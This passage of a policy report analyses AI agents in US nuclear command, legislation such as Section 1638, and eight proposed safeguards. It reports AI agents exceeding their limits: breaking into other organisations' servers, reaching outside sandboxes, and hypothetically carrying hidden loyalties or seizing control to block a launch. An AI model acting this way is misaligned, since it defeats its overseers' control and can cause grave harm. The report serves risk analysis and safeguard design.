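
Shanahan claims that enforcing prohibitions on agents will be far harder than directing them toward specific tasks. As an example, he cites a 2025 paper on how narrow training can make a language model misbehave more widely, but the paper did not directly compare the difficulty of the two.

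One reason to agree with him is that a single success shows an agent can do a task, but an agent could pass any number of trials and still do something forbidden later. Civilian tests and incidents also support him. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers while pursuing their assigned tasks with great persistence. The newest Claude models still reached outside their sandbox, or tried to, in at least 21% of Anthropic's scenarios.

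The same tests give some reason for doubt, because unauthorized use of outside resources fell to zero for five of six models after Anthropic added clear limits, a way to report flaws and an automatic check on each action. Engineers can also enforce some prohibitions without relying on the agent's behavior, such as by not connecting it to a transmitter, but they have no comparable way to guarantee that an agent will do a difficult task well.

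Shanahan's comparison also makes tasks look easier than they would be in nuclear command. Positive control must work every time, even during an attack that has damaged the equipment, and a few successful trials cannot establish that either. His claim is strongest for prohibitions that require judgment, such as "never forward an invalid order", and weakest for those that designers can enforce by leaving out a wire.

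### The case for wider use

#### Speed

Strategic Command wants AI to speed up human decisions, which here means doing the preparatory work faster so that leaders have longer to think. In a 2025 statement that Hays quotes, General Cotton also promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use.

Suppose a missile will arrive in 30 minutes, staff need 12 minutes to detect and assess it, and sending an order takes 5. The president then has 13 minutes to decide. If AI halved the time for detection and assessment, the president would have 19. Hays also describes Chinese and Russian weapons that threaten the satellites used for nuclear command, and losing satellites could shorten the time to decide.

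#### Understanding escalation

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the conservative Heritage Foundation opposes letting AI choose targets or courses of action. He does want models of how China's leaders make decisions, so that US planners can estimate how far a war could go before it provoked a nuclear response.

In Peters's invented example, a conventional US strike destroys a naval base on Hainan island. The model predicts a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input to their decision. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

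The comparison with people is fair. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* likewise argues that the relative value of AI decision support matters more than its absolute value. But it would be very hard to show that a model's percentages were better than a planner's guess. In Peters's example, the chance of a nuclear response is 12%. Ruling out a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level would take 24 similar crises without a nuclear response, and history offers far fewer.

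*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, describes using language models to explore how escalation happens, not to predict it. A researcher gives the models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then runs hundreds of simulated crises. A sequence of events that planners had overlooked is worth examining even if nobody knows how likely it is. The danger is that busy commanders will mistake the share of simulations that end in nuclear war for the probability of nuclear war.

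#### An automated US response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin go much further. In their 2024 article "America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever", they returned to their 2019 proposal for an automatic US response based on decisions made in advance. The Federation of American Scientists cites it as an example of analysts' support for delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems.

Under the proposal, a rival could no longer hope to escape retaliation by destroying the command system first. In one sense the president would still decide, by choosing the responses beforehand, much as Eisenhower did when he delegated authority to his commanders.

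But a commander holding Eisenhower's instructions could still doubt the evidence, whereas an automatic system that acted on warning would leave the sensors as the last safeguard. In the earlier calculation, when two independent sensors agreed on an ordinary day, there was a 91% chance of a real attack, so a system that fired whenever they agreed would be wrong about one time in eleven. Waiting for nuclear explosions on US territory, as Perimeter did on Soviet territory, would prevent most of these mistakes but give up the advantage of firing before the attack arrived.

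### How delay can calm a crisis

A panelist at the 2026 roundtable argued that delay can reduce the danger. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, diplomatic messages and other human contacts let governments act more slowly and with more restraint than accelerated decision-making would allow. During a delay, an apparent attack may turn out to be a fault, or a rival may explain an accident or back down.

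This is compatible with Strategic Command's argument only if leaders use the saved minutes to think. Participants in the 2025 workshop doubted that they would. They suggested that rapid AI analysis could encourage quicker decisions and increase the pace of a conflict, reducing the decision time the tool was meant to extend. In the example above, advisers might expect an answer as soon as the assessment was ready, and leaders would lose the six extra minutes.

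Delay weakens positive control. A country can safely wait only if enough of its weapons and its command system would survive an attack. Shanahan warns that AI might help a rival find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the weapons most likely to survive. Leaders who feared losing them might feel pressure to fire first. AI in one country's surveillance could therefore give another country less reason to wait, even if neither used AI in nuclear command.

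Workshop participants noted that governments can create decision time in other ways, some of which may be less risky than AI. Blair's proposed 24-hour wait before retaliation would add far more time than faster software could, but it would require a large investment in command systems that could survive an attack. The federation reports that the claimed benefits of AI have not been tested against such alternatives. The roundtable's argument is stronger for a crisis that develops over days, because saving a few minutes of processing then matters little. Strategic Command's case is strongest for a surprise attack on a force that cannot wait.

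### Refusal by crews and by agents

Replacing people with software affects obedience as well as speed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that human reluctance to obey unlawful or unethical orders has always limited what rulers can do. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and soldiers have often refused to help with coups. If AI systems took over that work, a ruler would need far fewer willing people.

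Agents would then answer to whoever controlled them. Developers might train a military system to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. A supplier might also give it a hidden loyalty to someone outside the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues write about coups, not nuclear crews, and about AI much more capable than any that existed at the time.

Davidson and colleagues' argument about refusal applies only partly to nuclear launches. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but a launch crew receives a short coded message that it can authenticate without learning the reasons for it. US missile crews also have overlapping duties, so others can act if one crew does not. Refusal is therefore more likely to matter among the senior officers in the conference, who hear the reasons. One of the paper's examples also shows the limits of refusal. In 1973 President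 Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, but the next official in line carried out the order.

#### Building agents that refuse

Developers could try to build agents that refuse unlawful or harmful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend training military AI to obey the law and reject orders to break it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) cites a 2009 proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for an "ethical regulator" that would stop an autonomous weapon from attacking an illegitimate target. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a paper on bias in AI, discusses "rebel agents" that refuse a harmful order and explain why. It suggests a design in which one part of the system ranks possible actions and another checks them against a set of norms.

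It is difficult to decide which orders an agent should refuse. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* notes that people sometimes disagree about this even in principle. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about the law. They also expect AI to have less context than people and to be easier to fool. A president might give a false justification for an unlawful strike, or an enemy might persuade the agent that a lawful order was illegal.

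Every such refusal of a valid order would be a failure of positive control. Suppose ten crews each control their own weapons, and each has a 30% chance of refusing an unlawful order and a 1% chance of wrongly refusing a valid one. The table compares human crews who decide independently with ten copies of one agent that always make the same decision.

| Outcome | Ten independent crews | Ten agents that decide alike |
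|---|---|---|
| All refuse an unlawful order | About 6 in a million | 30% |
| All refuse a valid order | Practically zero | 1% |

The agents would be much more likely to stop an unlawful attack completely. They would also create a 1% chance that no weapon would respond to a valid order, a chance that is close to zero with independent crews. Real crews influence one another, and copies of a model do not always behave alike, so actual results would fall between the columns. But the example shows that replacing crews with agents could improve negative control and still make retaliation less reliable. A rival that learned of this might doubt that it would face retaliation.

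Someone at the 2025 workshop suggested that an agent might take over and prevent a nuclear launch. This would be a form of capture, because the agent would be blocking a valid order without authority. Many people would be grateful if the launch rested on a false warning, but nobody could count on the agent to intervene only in those cases.

### What a rival believes about command

A command system can increase the risk of war even when it works perfectly. Shanahan uses the nuclear analyst James Acton's definition of stability, under which two countries are stable if neither has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its forces' posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Under this definition, a false belief that the other country might use them is enough to undermine stability.

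| What a rival believes | What the rival might do |
|---|---|
| An intruder or an agent could fire the weapons | Raise its own readiness, or attack first to destroy them |
| The command system cannot deliver a valid order | Take more risks, because retaliation looks unlikely |
| The weapons will fire automatically on warning | Expect less time in a crisis and shorten its own deliberations |
| Someone could forge the leaders' messages | Distrust a genuine assurance that a launch was an accident |

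Workshop participants discussed the third belief most directly. They feared that governments would assume the worst and conclude that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. They reported that the United States and China each already assume the other is pursuing AI for nuclear purposes. In a background paper, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, adds that AI exercises, tests and routine software updates could make a rival's intentions harder to recognize.

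One country's belief that another has lost control can also reinforce itself, even if neither has lost control of anything. If the first country raises its readiness because of this belief, the second will detect the change and may prepare for an attack. Those preparations will then look like evidence of the danger that the first country feared.

Reassurance is difficult because a government would have to reveal how its command system works, which might help an attacker. Some governments may not want to reassure anyone. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and its experiments suggest one reason a leader might want rivals to believe that a launch would be automatic. That belief might deter an attack in one crisis but provoke one in another.

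### The value of expert judgment without access

None of these experts can publish what a classified command system contains. Long worked on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, and Shanahan set up Project Maven and led the Pentagon's AI center before he retired in 2020. Their experience makes them better than most people at judging what is plausible. But readers cannot tell which of their claims rest on classified knowledge, and that knowledge goes out of date.

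Lack of access also limits outside analysts who rely on reports. The New Paradigms Forum discusses a media account of Maven's operators approving the software's conclusions one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." It concedes that an outsider cannot tell whether the operators had stopped thinking or had become much better at targeting with the software's help.

Expert judgment is most useful here when readers can check the reasoning. Readers can follow the argument that an agent able to write orders is more dangerous than one that only forwards them. But Long's view that AI false alarms pose a modest risk depends on error rates that no outsider has seen. When he and the 2025 workshop disagree about planning, readers can compare their definitions but not their data.

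The number of experts who agree is a poor measure of certainty. Peters and Shanahan quote the same statement by General Cotton, and Peters also quotes Shanahan. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded both of the federation's events, and the organizers chose who attended. The participants may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from separate studies.

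These judgments may also change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on stability could shift as people gain knowledge and experience of it. Someone with access to classified systems could find out which networks an agent can reach, but not how the whole system would behave in a real nuclear crisis, which Shanahan believes no current model or simulation can capture.

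## Rules and proposed safeguards: what each protects and what it costs

Nearly all government rules on AI in nuclear forces reserve the launch decision for people, and no government has publicly proposed giving it to an AI agent. Experts expect agents to work before the decision, preparing information for it, or afterward, relaying the messages that carry it out. Whether a rule applies to those agents often depends on small details of its wording.

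### Section 1638 and whether it binds

Congress sets US defense policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act covers AI in nuclear forces. According to AGORA's archived copy, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three ways AI might do so: by affecting how weapons function, by interfering with "the validation of communications from command authorities", or by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

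The third item gets the most attention, and it is the only one that Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) summarizes. The second matters more for agents that carry messages. If an agent checked whether an order was genuine, or could change the codes that crews use to check it, a fault in the agent could compromise validation even if people took every other step.

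The section is a weak legal restraint. Part of it is a "sense of Congress", which, according to the Congressional Research Service, only expresses an opinion, even in an enacted law. The sentence on safeguards is a separate statement of policy, which is a firmer commitment, but it uses "should". The section also assigns no duty to any official and doesn't provide for any test, report or penalty.

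The sense of Congress also supports using AI in strategic communications, early warning and planning. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning and communications while people keep the final decision. The rule about human action would therefore not cover a warning agent that misled a president, because a person would still give the order.

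### Older policies with a wider reach

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further than section 1638 by committing the United States to keep a human "in the loop" whenever an action is critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. That wording covers both agents that shape what leaders see and agents that carry orders. But this was an executive policy, which a president can change without Congress, and it did not specify which actions are critical or what the human must be able to check. A person who approves an agent's summary without seeing the data would therefore be in the loop only formally.

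US nuclear surety policy, the rules for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control, is older still. Unlike the newer texts on AI, the Energy Department's 2026 order covers both halves of the always/never rule. It deals mainly with the weapons and the equipment that controls them, so it offers little protection against a misleading intelligence report.

### The defense acts for fiscal 2026 and 2027

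The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 has nearly two dozen AI provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes none that are specific to nuclear command, but several that would apply to it. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the Defense Department's AI, covering threats such as corrupted training data and unauthorized access. Section 1533 requires a common framework for assessing AI models.

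The assessments may miss the most sensitive systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the department is required to assess only "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year. An agent in a nuclear command post could easily have fewer. The framework is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to complete the first assessments.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft does not ban AI from nuclear targeting and that the House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate failed to take up its bill in July, when a procedural vote went 50 to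 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

The committee's draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require human oversight, testing and a way to switch off systems that misbehave. But it would exempt several categories from these requirements, including autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Lawyers could read this as exempting an agent that manages a communications network, although other parts of the bill cover AI more generally.

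#### Senator Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), is stricter. Introduced in the Senate on June 2, it would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for nuclear target selection or for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The ban on target selection covers one kind of agent that shapes information. It is less clear what "execution" covers. If it includes carrying the order, the bill might forbid an agent from finding a working route for a valid message, but the bill wouldn't restrict message-carrying agents if the word means only the final step at the weapon.

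The bill also contradicts itself by listing nuclear target selection and launch among the "high-consequence" uses that a senior official may approve after testing, and then banning them outright. Its definition of high-consequence use mentions NC3 as a whole, but NC3 is not on the list of categories that the defense secretary must designate, so a secretary could leave a warning or communications agent out of the approval process.

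The bill would also require AI suppliers to report stolen models, tampering and corrupted training data to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and unauthorized actions by a model. These reports could help engineers repair a system before a crisis, but they would come far too late during one.

Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes a shorter bill that would ban AI from the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons. The stated reason is that the decision should belong to the president alone, but this does not settle what AI may do to the information the president receives.

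### International statements

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This differs from the policy in section 1638, though Nextgov treats the two as the same. A machine that carried out a human decision with no further human action would be consistent with the Lima statement but contrary to the principle in section 1638.

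The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in a paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing decisions as well as executing them, as the United States also did in its posture review.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Most countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against it and are unlikely to change their practice because of it.

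| Text | Legal force | Agents that shape information | Agents that carry or check orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Enacted, but worded as policy | Encourages AI in early warning | Protects the validation of communications |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Executive policy | Human in the loop for critical actions | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Political statement | Not covered | Not covered |
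| UN resolution, 2025 | Not binding | Covered in general terms | Covered in general terms |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | Not law by mid-October 2026 | No ban on nuclear targeting | Bans only the launch decision |
| Gillibrand's bill | Proposed | Bans target selection | Depends on the meaning of "execution" |

In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long calls agreements to keep a human central to decisions the "lowest-hanging fruit". He thinks later efforts will have to address verification and transparency, which are sensitive subjects for any nuclear command.

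### Eight safeguards and their costs

Engineers need more guidance than a rule about human control to build a system that people can control. Officials, legislators and analysts have suggested more specific measures, some for nuclear command and others for military AI in general. The table compares eight of them.

| Safeguard | Capture it limits | Cost to reliable use | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
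| No agents on nuclear networks | Agents that exceed orders or obey hidden instructions | Slower repair of broken links, weaker cyber defense | Sound in principle, but operators sometimes leave connections open |
| Read-only access | Agents that alter or send messages | People must make every change | Engineers can test the barrier; no public trial in nuclear command |
| Separately built models and sensors | Corruption of a single source | Disagreement can delay a true warning | Strong for sensors, weak for models |
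| Authentication outside the agent | Forged orders | A damaged genuine order may fail | Long use with human crews, none public with agents |
| Disclosure of AI use | Misleading information | Discussion time, and distrust of true warnings | Indirect |
| Independent testing | Flaws from any source, if testers find them | Slower fielding and repairs | Good at finding flaws, poor at proving there are none |
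| Manual fallback | Blocked orders and withdrawn models | Staff time and duplicate equipment | Some, from equipment failures |
| Crisis communication links | Harm after a false warning or an accident | Minutes spent waiting for a reply | Mixed |

### Limiting an agent's access

#### Keeping agents off nuclear networks

Avin and Amadae recommend keeping machine learning out of nuclear command. Applying this to AI agents would remove the danger that an agent with a valid account exceeds its orders or follows an instruction that an enemy has hidden in a document. It would not stop a human intruder or cover the intelligence systems outside nuclear command that inform nuclear decisions.

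How much excluding agents weakens positive control depends on what they would have done. People would have to restore damaged links themselves, perhaps during an attack. Losing agents for cyber defense would be harder to accept, because attackers now use AI to look for flaws. Gillibrand evidently thought that loss too great, since her bill says its bans do not cover AI used to defend military networks and weapon systems.

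Separation protects a system only if no connection remains. The Claude models that broke into other organizations' systems used internet connections that their operators believed were closed. A command that banned agents would still need to check regularly that none could get in through a maintenance computer or a supplier's update.

#### Read-only access

The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with limited tasks such as detecting anomalies, sorting images and finding cyber vulnerabilities. It wants "firebreaks" so that a tool cannot move into more sensitive work without new review, testing and authorization. Read-only access would be a technical way to enforce such a limit. It would keep an agent from sending or changing messages, but the agent could still expose secrets or write a misleading summary.

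The drawback is that people must act on whatever the agent finds. If restoring a broken route took four changes, and a person needed 90 seconds to check and make each one, the repair would take six minutes. That is all the time the president gained in the earlier example when AI halved the work of detecting and assessing an attack.

The evidence for read-only access comes from ordinary engineering, since testers can establish that a connection carries data in only one direction without predicting how a model will behave. Anthropic's results with clear limits and automatic checks support restrictions in general more than read-only access, because those models could still act on their surroundings.

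### Independent sources and separate authentication

#### Models and sensors

Comparing different kinds of sensors helped staff reject the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Commands could similarly require agreement between models from different developers, which would limit the damage from one compromised supplier. But as the redundancy calculation showed, requiring agreement lets either source block a true warning, and the benefit depends heavily on the sources making independent errors.

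A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered faster adoption of advanced models "from multiple vendors", according to Basumallik and colleagues. Having several suppliers would help if one withdrew its model. But the models could still make the same mistakes, as separately built models often do. Data from a second sensor of a different type is therefore better evidence than a second model's reading of the same data.

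#### Authenticating orders

Keeping agents away from the sealed authenticators that crews use would preserve a check that does not depend on a model, much as permissive action links do for the weapons. Section 1638 comes closest to proposing this, where it addresses validation. Even an agent that carried the message could not produce a valid order without the codes, and neither could an outside intruder.

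The authentication check does not prevent an agent from delaying or losing the message, and it cannot detect that a president gave a genuine order because of a false warning. It can also block a genuine order if the message arrives damaged or the crew missed a change of codes. Decades of use provide some evidence that crews can authenticate orders reliably, but no public test has included an agent in the communication path.

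Long suggests that agents could update cryptographic keys. That would undermine this safeguard, because the agents would then be part of the authentication process even if they never handled a launch order.

### Disclosure and testing

#### Telling decision-makers about AI

Gillibrand's bill would go further than Shanahan's proposal to disclose the use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. For high-consequence uses, it would give the responsible person access to the information needed to understand an important output, as far as technically feasible.

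Disclosing AI's role limits capture through altered information, because people who know where a claim came from can ask for the original data. A president would learn very little from a general notice such as "AI contributed to this report." A useful notice would identify the specific claim, the data behind it and whether a person had checked that data. Reading it would take time in a short conference, and it might lead someone who distrusts AI to reject a true warning.

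The experiments on automation bias show that labels can influence judgment, but this is only indirect evidence about disclosure. No published study has tested whether disclosure helps national leaders catch an agent's errors without making them dismiss its correct findings.

#### Testing by people who did not build the system

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common way to assess AI for NC3 and for work on warheads. Testers would stage attacks on a model and measure how often it makes things up, using data from the job it would do. They would also have operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, to study overreliance. Testing with operators would address one of the main criticisms of existing experiments, which is that they rarely test models and trained staff together.

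The memo would put Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office in charge of the assessments. Both know the subject, but neither would be fully independent, because Strategic Command would use many of the systems and the AI office is building agents for commanders. The Pentagon's operational testing office is more independent of the programs, and the Senate committee's draft would give it a large role. But Liang notes that the latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

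Testing can reveal flaws that an intruder, a supplier or the agent itself might exploit, as it did in the weapons programs that GAO reviewed in 2018. But a test that finds no flaws is weaker evidence that none exist, for the reasons given in the discussion of certification.

Updates also create a conflict between the two requirements. Under the Coons–Reed bill, a verification would remain valid for three years and cover a "substantially similar variant". At the pace of Anthropic's Mythos 5 releases, a developer would issue around 14 updates in that time, and versions that look similar on paper can behave quite differently. The bill does require appropriate tests after changes, as directed by the testing office. Strict retesting would protect negative control but could delay an urgent repair to a communication system.

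### Fallback and communication in a crisis

#### Crews that can work without the agent

Gillibrand's bill would bar officials from approving a high-consequence system until there were procedures for continuing the mission if the system failed or someone compromised it. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 addresses the same problem by ordering the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the skills of military personnel. Being able to continue without the system limits how much control anyone can gain by blocking it, whether the cause is an intruder, a faulty agent or a company that withdraws its model.

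A written procedure is of little use if nobody has practiced it. Suppose an automated link fails once in 1,000 attempts, and practiced crews can then deliver the order by hand 95% of the time. Both methods would fail in 5 of 100,000 attempts. If out-of-practice crews succeeded only 60% of the time, both would fail in 40 of 100,000, eight times as often. These figures are invented, and they assume that whatever disabled the link did not also affect the crews, though an attack might well disable both.

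Practicing the fallback takes staff time, and the command has to maintain the older equipment as well as the new. The 2010 missile outage is some evidence for having a fallback, since the Air Force said an airborne launch center could have taken over. But nobody could have halted an unauthorized launch attempt during the outage, so a fallback has to preserve the ability to stop an unauthorized launch as well as the ability to carry out an authorized one.

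In another essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda writes that the program for screening nuclear personnel will need to expand as AI enters command systems. He cites public reports of people whose behavior changed after they used AI. Screening could help identify staff who have come to trust an agent too readily, but it cannot make the agent reliable.

#### Talking to the other side

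The federation's roundtable mentioned CATALINK, an Institute for Security and Technology proposal for a resilient communication system that leaders of several countries could use in a crisis. Such a system might keep capture in one country from causing a war by letting that country's leaders explain that a missile launch was unauthorized or that an alarm was false, but it does not prevent the capture itself.

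Waiting for an explanation takes time, and a rival might lie to delay retaliation. The communication link would also need strong authentication, because someone could forge a leader's voice. An agent that translated or summarized messages on the link could introduce an error during a crisis, so adding AI there might defeat the link's purpose.

The historical evidence is mixed. A direct link helps only if people use it promptly and the message reaches the staff who need it. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963 and used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. But Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not reach the Russian radar crews, and India took two days to acknowledge its accidental missile launch in 2022.

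### Prohibition or bounded tasks

Some experts doubt that any set of safeguards would justify giving agents access to nuclear command. Avin and Amadae argue for exclusion because engineers need to be able to fully examine the software. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), director Daryl Kimball argues more broadly that AI in nuclear operations will probably increase the risk of miscalculation, and that its speed threatens human oversight of both war plans and the decision to use them.

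Long and many participants in the federation's roundtable prefer to judge each task separately, comparing an agent with the current system, which also makes mistakes. They see little to gain from being for or against AI in general.

Much of the disagreement is about whether limits on what agents may do would last. Army Cyber Command already plans to loosen the restrictions on its agents as they improve, and a nuclear command would face similar pressure to loosen its own if its agents performed well for years. Supporters of a ban can reasonably argue that "no agents" is easier to check than a long list of permissions. Those who favor allowing bounded tasks can reply that equipment can enforce some permissions too, and that a ban would leave people doing work that agents may do better.

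A ban on all AI would also require removing software already in use. Kimball quotes the commander of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", particularly for interpreting large amounts of data. The commander did not specify whether this included NC3 or agents. The Federation of American Scientists reports that simpler AI is already used in early-warning sensors. A ban limited to agents would let such software stay if it defined an agent by what the program can do rather than by the kind of model it uses.

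Neither approach solves the problem of convincing a rival. Outsiders cannot see what software runs inside a command post, and a government that opened its systems to inspection might expose their weaknesses. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A government could describe its tests and fallback procedures without revealing its code, but a rival would still have to take much of the description on trust.

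The two sides disagree about fewer tasks than their general positions suggest. Neither wants an agent to be able to write a launch order, and Avin and Amadae accepted machine learning for monitoring supply chains. Jobs such as repairing networks and updating keys are harder to decide because they are routine maintenance but require access that could let an agent block or compromise an order. The case for prohibiting agents from those jobs is stronger until developers show that the agent stays within its limits and crews show that they can manage without it.
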